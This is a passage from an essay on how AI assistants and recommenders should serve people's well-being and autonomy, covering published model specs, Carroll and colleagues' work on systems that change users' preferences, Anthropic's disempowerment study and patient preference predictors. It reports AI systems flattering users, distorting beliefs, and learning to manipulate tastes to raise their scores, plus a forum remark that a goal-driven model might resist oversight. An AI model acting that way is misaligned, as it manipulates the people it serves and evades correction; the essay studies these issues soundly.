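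Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that automated systems follow standards that suit their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected could agree on. We already judge doctors and librarians partly in this way. A librarian who recommends only what a reader will finish fastest is doing the job badly, even if the reader rates the recommendations highly. Such standards avoid the need to work out what is good for each person, much as Griffin's neutral government does. But people who disagree about well-being will also disagree about what a good assistant does, and a utilitarian will want to know whether people are better off under one set of standards than another. That requires some evidence of their well-being, so anyone evaluating the standards still has to interpret choices and ratings.

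### The rules that developers publish

Two large developers have published standards of roughly this kind. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. In the October 2025 version (*Model Spec*, 2025), OpenAI aims, as far as is safe and feasible, "to maximize users' autonomy" and their ability to use the tool according to their needs. This is close to Sugden's idea of opportunity, since it concerns what users can do more than how their lives go.

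OpenAI writes in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that models should help users "make their own best decisions". The models should avoid steering people with an agenda, but should also try to understand their goals and criticise their ideas when appropriate. The quoted phrase combines two aims that can conflict, because a person's own decision may not be her best one. Criticism can serve both aims, since it can improve the decision and still leave it with her. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that an update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. If Ron asks a chatbot how much of drug B will cure his pneumonia, and drug B does not cure pneumonia, answering only that question would do him no good.

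In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude AI models. The document distinguishes what a user immediately wants from the deeper goal behind her request, and Anthropic also asks Claude to give weight to her long-term well-being. The constitution treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, which is a version of the informed-preference test. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to decide matters in their own lives, and generally to favour autonomy when someone wants help with something legal that endangers only herself. So Anthropic accepts that a user can be wrong about her own well-being, but usually wants Claude to let her decide.

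Neither company gives a formula for weighing these considerations, and they probably couldn't. Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. OpenAI was already using the Model Spec as its starting point when it trained the flattering version of GPT-4o, but the feedback still led the model to act against the Spec.

### Combining the evidence

If choices and ratings are evidence of well-being, a system should use several kinds of evidence and allow for the flaws in each. Averaging them is not enough. Suppose a video app has these signals about one user, on a scale from 0 to 10.

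| Signal | Prank videos | Cookery lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | 9 | 5 |
| Rating straight afterwards | 7 | 6 |
| Rating a week later | 3 | 7 |
| Average | 6.3 | 6.0 |

The pranks have a higher average than the cookery lessons. But suppose the company interviews a small sample of users at length and finds that viewing time overstates the benefit of such videos by 4 and immediate ratings overstate it by 2. After correction, the pranks score 5, 5 and 3, for an average of 4.3, which is below the cookery lessons' average.

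The result depends on what the company took as the true benefit in those interviews. A hedonist would want to know how people felt while watching, and might distrust the rating given a week later because it relies on memory. An informed-preference theorist would ask which videos people would choose if they had all this information. Griffin might count learning to cook as an accomplishment, even for someone who didn't much care about it. As with Hausman's good and bad judges, the company has to settle the dispute between these theories before it can call a gap between two signals an error, unless the theories agree about the case. They probably agree about a user who loses sleep to videos she regrets.

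If choosing is itself part of a good life, better estimates of the outcome are not enough. The system's designers should either include the value of leaving the decision to the user in its objective, as in the gym example, or forbid the system to make certain decisions at all. Someone who believes in a right to decide has reason to prefer the prohibition, because a large enough benefit could outweigh whatever value the objective gives to the user's choice. So does a utilitarian who doubts the system's estimates of large benefits.

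The designers have to check that a user is really deciding. A feed that picks ten videos out of millions and lets her choose one leaves her only a small part of the decision. She has more control if she can set the rule for picking them, as Twitter users could by switching to the chronological list. But the company still has to choose a good default for people who never set a rule.

### Paternalism on a large scale

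All this may seem to invite companies to decide what is good for people. A company that replaces clicks with its own estimate of users' interests gives itself permission to overrule them, and it can overrule hundreds of millions of people at once. A meddling friend makes mistakes about one person, whose other friends may disagree with the meddler. If engineers who care a lot about health build that priority into a system, it will push everybody in the same direction, and there may be nobody outside its influence to compare them with.

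Like a financial adviser who earns commission, a company that profits from attention has a reason to conclude that attention is good for people, and outsiders can't easily check an estimate of well-being that only the company can calculate. Griffin's argument from ignorance is weaker against these companies than against governments, because the companies already know a great deal about their users, but his argument from autonomy is just as strong. Control is another worry. One commenter on a forum thread about *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people prefer models that simply follow instructions, because a model with its own long-term goals might conclude that it should resist human oversight for the greater good.

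The objection is serious, but going back to clicks does not answer it. A company that maximises viewing time also chooses which of a user's wishes to serve, and it favours the ones she acts on fastest. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this can leave her with no benefit while she appears to be getting what she wants.

How a system acts on its estimate of a person's interests matters more. A chatbot that tells a man he probably owes his sister an apology is doing what Mill allowed any acquaintance to do. The man can argue with it, ignore it or ask someone else. A feed that stops showing him his sister's angry posts, because it predicts they will upset him, has made a decision for him that he may never discover. So the case for letting a system act on its estimate is much stronger when it gives advice than when it chooses what people see. A feed has to choose, but it can do so by goals that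 users have set. A woman who has asked for half an hour a day can see whether the app kept to that limit, but she can't check a company's claim that a second half-hour was good for her.

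## What if the system changes what people want, or must choose for someone who cannot?

Three months later, the woman who asked for half an hour a day might ask the same app for two hours. Giving her two hours would still follow her stated wishes, but she may want them only because of what the app has been showing her. In that case, her request is poor evidence that the app is good for her. Choices, ratings and stated goals are good evidence of a person's interests only if the system that collects them isn't also shaping them.

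*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her digital assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and order her fast food. Whatever the assistant does now, it will go against one of her instructions. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may soothe her worries about her health until she can eat badly without guilt. She ends up satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

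Engineers usually describe a system's task with a single reward function, which scores each step the system takes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions R_θ, where θ stands for a person's preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she would score a step. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same step may score 10 by one θ and 1 by another, so we can't add up the scores until we decide which θ to use. If no course of action is best by every θ the person could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous".

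Suppose, with invented figures, that a recommender can show a woman a documentary, a string of angry clips or a plain list of whatever is new on each of two evenings. She scores an evening with a documentary at 5, with the list at 4 and with the clips at 1. But one evening of clips permanently changes her tastes, so that she then scores clips at 10, the list at 4 and documentaries at 1. She has become easier to please, since angry clips are in endless supply. These are the totals if she gets the same thing on both evenings.

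| Scored by | Documentaries | Clips | Plain list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her original tastes | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Her changed tastes | 2 | 20 | 8 |
| The tastes she has each evening | 10 | 11 | 8 |

If the recommender's objective is the total of the scores she gives each evening, it will show her clips. They score 4 points less than documentaries on the first evening and 5 points more on each later evening. Over n evenings documentaries score 5n and clips score 10n − 9, so after 30 evenings the clips lead by 291 to 150. Software that tries out sequences and keeps the best-scoring one will find this strategy even if nobody intends it. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with one possible, permanent change in a person's preferences. If the average score after the change is higher than any average the system could get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead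 will bring the change about.

The same scores could describe a recommender that offers her string quartets instead of clips. She finds the first evening difficult but loves quartets for the rest of her life. Most people would think the recommender had done her a favour, much as Griffin allowed that serving him caviar might be worthwhile as part of some sensible training of his palate. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence in their own examples can also seem welcome if the story changes and the mathematics stays the same. A rule based only on the scores therefore cannot permit the quartets and forbid the clips.

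### Earlier tastes, later tastes or neither

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. Scoring each evening by the tastes she has at the time favours the clips. Scoring both evenings by the tastes she ends up with favours the clips even more, by 20 to 10, because it leaves out how little she liked them at first. The second rule appeals to people who think we judge best in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles it, since raters judge an answer after it may have flattered or persuaded them.

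Scoring by her original tastes leads the recommender to documentaries, but it also rules out the quartets and holds her to whatever she happened to want when the engineers measured her preferences. If she had started out fond of angry clips and were growing out of them, the recommender would score better by drawing her back. The rule also doesn't reliably prevent the system from influencing people. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to, but once he was a poet he would be unhappy and hate it. If the assistant is scored by his original preferences, it should talk him into becoming a poet and keep him from quitting.

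A rule could instead use the tastes she would have had if the system had done nothing. This allows for ordinary growing up, but the quartets count in the system's favour only if she would have come to love them anyway, so a music teacher could never get credit for changing a pupil's tastes. The rule also fails Derek, who would have kept his ambition if left alone. A stricter version forbids the system to alter the natural course of her tastes. This rules out both the clips and the quartets, and in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the system would not be allowed to do anything.

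Another rule makes the system plan only one step ahead, so it gains nothing by changing her. In the example it would show documentaries, since 5 is more than 1, and would never try the quartets. But some influence is rewarded immediately. A clickbait headline gets a click today but leaves the reader trusting the site less tomorrow. Only a system that plans further ahead will learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

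A designer could also declare one set of preferences correct, such as those the person would have if fully informed. This is the only one of the eight rules that could permit the quartets and forbid the clips, but only because someone has already decided which tastes are better. It therefore has all the problems of ideal advisers. And if Derek's ambition is the preference declared correct, this rule makes him miserable too.

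The last rule is Carroll and colleagues' own. The system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the actions that pass, it must choose one that can't be improved under one set of preferences without being made worse under another. Suppose that showing the plain list counts as doing nothing. The clips fail because they score 2 under her original tastes, while the list scores 8. The documentaries also fail, even though she likes them and they don't change her, because they score 2, less than the list, under tastes she would have only if the recommender showed her clips. Carroll and colleagues admit that their rule may often allow the system only to do nothing.

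They also grant that their model cannot directly express a person's preferences about being influenced, and those preferences seem to explain much of the difference between the two stories. A woman who signs up for a music course has agreed to let it change her tastes, but nobody asked her about the clips. Asking first would be a sensible rule for a recommender, but it would not settle everything. She has to agree to the quartets before she can appreciate them, and people also change their minds about what they have agreed to, as Alice did.

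Some utilitarians will object less to the clips. Heathwood counts the desires a person has while she has them, so if the scores measure how far the recommender satisfies her, the clips are better for her by 11 to 10. A hedonist will agree if the scores measure enjoyment. Either can still object that angry clips may make her unpleasant to live with, or doubt that her 10 after the change means twice as much as her 5 before it. People whose preferences have adapted to poor options may also give high scores. Someone who thinks autonomy is part of a good life can also object that she did not choose to become a person who likes angry clips. If making that choice herself was worth more than 1 point, she would have been better off with documentaries.

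### Markets that make the wants they satisfy

Economists face the same problem on a larger scale. The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics is that, under demanding conditions, a competitive market reaches an outcome in which nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. "Better off" is defined by people's preferences, which the theorem treats as fixed. Two theoretical preprints from 2026 examine what happens to this reasoning when software can shape those preferences. Neither tests its claims on data.

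Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, considers an economy with artificial general intelligence, in which software shops and negotiates for people as well as persuading them. In place of welfare that depends only on the goods x_i that person i has, Perrier writes

W_i(x_i, r_i, s),

where r_i stands for the person's rights to decide and s for the institutions that govern things like manipulation and delegation. The difference between what a person's software agent pursues and W_i measures how badly it represents them. Perrier then shows that the theorem still holds if these additional matters have prices, or if institutions assign, govern or fix them. The proof is the familiar one applied to a longer list of goods.

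This gives sufficient conditions for efficiency, but does not prove that markets fail people whenever their autonomy lacks protection. And because Perrier compares only outcomes under the same institutions, an economy can pass the test even if everyone would be better off with stricter rules against manipulation. Perrier also assumes that autonomy is part of welfare, and holds that satisfying a preference someone else induced is not equivalent to satisfying one a person formed herself. That is plausible for the clips, but the quartets suggest that it depends on how the preference came about.

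Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, makes a similar claim without the mathematics. A system can become very good at satisfying wants that it "helps to induce, intensify, or narrow", so a record of satisfied preferences may no longer indicate how well people are living. Ruan would judge systems by what they add to people's lasting ability to flourish, which is close to Sen's answer to deprivation. The system's influence on wants is a good reason to distrust the record, but it doesn't show that those wants are worthless. Ruan's alternative also requires a view of what flourishing is, which preference theories were meant to avoid.

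### Influence in real conversations

Anthropic has looked for signs of this kind of influence in how people use its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. The first two conditions resemble Sumner's requirements that a happy person be informed and judge by her own standards. Relying on someone else's judgement does not by itself count as disempowerment, because the definition concerns whether the result fits a person's values more than whether she produced it herself. A man who lets a chatbot write his apology, for example, is disempowered only if the apology misrepresents him.

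A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs or the user handed it moral judgements or personal decisions. They took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one graded the potential for disempowerment in the rest from none to severe.

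Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in ten thousand conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about health, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

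They also searched for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them, for example by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. Most still held the beliefs. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted against their values. Some had sent romantic messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report that they regret its advice.

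The ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. So did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. The share was well below average when users had acted against their values or made judgements that were not their own. Users therefore seem to rate harmful conversations badly only when they notice the harm. But the method partly explains this contrast, because the researchers often identified the last two kinds of case by the user's regret, and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it badly.

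Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind developers use to score answers in training. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and the share of such answers hardly changed. Training on scores like these may therefore do little to correct the problem.

Unlike the experiments on flattery, the study has no comparison group, so it cannot show that the same users would have rated a more challenging reply lower. It covers one company's product and looks at each conversation in isolation, and the company's own models did most of the grading. Their grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure treats "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Disempowerment potential became more common among rated conversations during 2025, but Sharma and colleagues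 cannot say whether the chatbot changed or whether more vulnerable people began to leave ratings.

They also suggest that the ratings may be high because people have a lasting wish to defer. Some people would rather not decide for themselves, like the anxious woman who was better off when her family found her a job. To tell whether a user is like her, we would need to know what the user thinks of the arrangement when the chatbot is not there to reassure them.

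### How well relatives predict

Influence raises a difficulty because a person has different preferences at different times. A patient in a coma raises another because she has no present preference about whether to start dialysis, and someone has to decide. Under the law in many places, a surrogate, usually a close relative, should decide as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have chosen if she could, and the moral claim that her doctors should act on that choice.

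Relatives often wrongly predict what treatment a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers asked the patients, who could still decide for themselves, what treatment they would want in imaginary situations such as a coma after a stroke, and separately asked the surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates the patients had picked did no better than those the law would have appointed, and several studies found that doctors did worse than either.

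*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, gives a similar median of 71 per cent, with half of the results between 64 and 75. Shalowitz and colleagues report that discussing the patient's wishes made surrogates no more accurate, but the dementia review includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed them did considerably better.

Even the 68 per cent may flatter relatives, because people agree about many of these situations. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 195 out of 200 patients said they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Their surrogates predicted the answer correctly 96 per cent of the time, but anyone who simply said yes for everybody would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

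kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Given how often each group said yes, chance alone would produce about 95.1 per cent agreement, so kappa is only 0.18, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. In another scenario from the study, it was slightly below zero. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. That is too harsh if "chance" means a coin toss, but surrogates in the stroke scenarios knew little about how their own relative differed from everyone else.

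### Predicting from strangers, or from old emails

If relatives mostly know what people in general want, a simple rule might do as well. Shalowitz and colleagues tried one based on surveys of Americans that uses no information about the patient except her prognosis. It predicts that she wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that she does not want it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent. Both figures exceed 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier.

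In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, which they called a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would ask many people about their age, religion, education, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of people like a particular patient to estimate what she would want.

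Critics complained that this treats the patient as a member of a group. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* with a version that adjusts a language model to one person, using material such as their emails, health records and social media posts. In principle it could also give reasons. For example, it might show that in 1990 a man wrote to a friend that he would never want to be kept alive if he could no longer talk to his family. His children could then consider whether he still thought so thirty years later.

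The evidence so far is thin. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first predictor built with machine learning, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). Relatives usually predict about as accurately, although they were answering different questions about different people. Two of the predictor's developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier doubted that a personalised language model would work. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished and formally tested a prototype of their own.

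Suppose a predictor answers 70.6 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a daughter answers 68 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the predictor is right only about 53 per cent of the time, which is a weak reason to overrule her. When they agree, they are right about 84 per cent of the time. On these figures, the predictor would be most useful as a second opinion. In practice, both would probably find the same cases easy, so they would be right less than 84 per cent of the time when they agree.

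It is also unclear what a predictor should predict. Researchers who wanted to build one for resuscitation decisions write on a BMJ blog that they soon had to ask whether it should predict the instruction in a patient's file or the one she would have wanted. This is the dispute over actual and informed preferences again. A predictor trained on people's answers to imaginary scenarios also learns their mistakes. Healthy people who fail to foresee how well they would adapt to a disability will say they would refuse treatment they might later be glad of, and an accurate predictor will repeat their mistake. Preferences also change, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their wishes about end-of-life care unpredictably.

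Nobody can check a prediction of what an incapacitated patient would want, because the patient cannot answer. As Earp and colleagues point out, even a patient who recovers may not want what she would have wanted beforehand. Researchers can only test predictors on people who can still say what they want.

### A correct prediction is not a choice

The main objection to this is that a decision about a patient should come from her own values. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* says that predictors based on population data threaten her autonomy because they rely on facts like her age or race. Starke and Jox thought that respecting her also required understanding her reasons, which relatives learn by sharing her life. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know that a grandfather would not want treatment in a coma, even if nobody knows why.

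The objection is right that a correct prediction is not a choice. In the fixed-outcome test, a life went better by an amount a if the person chose the outcome for herself. An unconscious patient cannot choose now, so she doesn't gain a whether her daughter, her doctor or a computer works out what she would have wanted. Using the computer instead of her daughter therefore takes no choice away from her. Her preference still matters as evidence, and the best predictor of it is the one that is right most often. Using group data may feel disrespectful, but a daughter who says "most people wouldn't want this" is using it too.

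How much this evidence matters depends on the theory of well-being. If the patient may recover, her likely preference helps to show whether she will find her life worth living afterwards, which any utilitarian should care about. If she will never wake up, a hedonist thinks nothing more can be good or bad for her. A desire theorist may think keeping her on a machine she would have hated still frustrates what she wanted. Someone who believes in a right to decide will follow her wishes even if doing so adds nothing to her well-being.

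Her choice matters if she made one while she could, for example by leaving written instructions or asking that her daughter decide. If she appointed her daughter, she may have wanted her daughter's judgement, mistakes included, and replacing the daughter with a more accurate predictor would override a decision she actually made. But another woman may care more about getting the right treatment than about who chooses it. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people say in advance whether they would prefer a surrogate or a predictor, which would let them choose the method even if they can't foresee every treatment.

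*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Of these, 21 supported the use of predictors. The other five would not use one because they based decisions on what was best for the patient rather than on what she would have chosen. A common theme was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made, whatever the patient would have preferred. Some also feared that hospitals might use predictors to refuse expensive care. This fear is reasonable, since a hospital that pays for the treatment and owns the predictor has a financial interest in what it predicts.

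A personalised predictor is also less reliable if the person it learns from relied heavily on a chatbot. Some users in Anthropic's study had Claude write their most personal messages and later felt that the words were not theirs. A predictor that learned from such messages would partly predict what the chatbot would say.

If the patient wakes up and can decide again, her doctors should ask her, even if they are 95 per cent sure of her answer and the predictor is right more often than she is about how she will feel in a year. They can tell her what it predicts, but if they act on the prediction without asking, they take the choice away from her, even when the prediction is correct.
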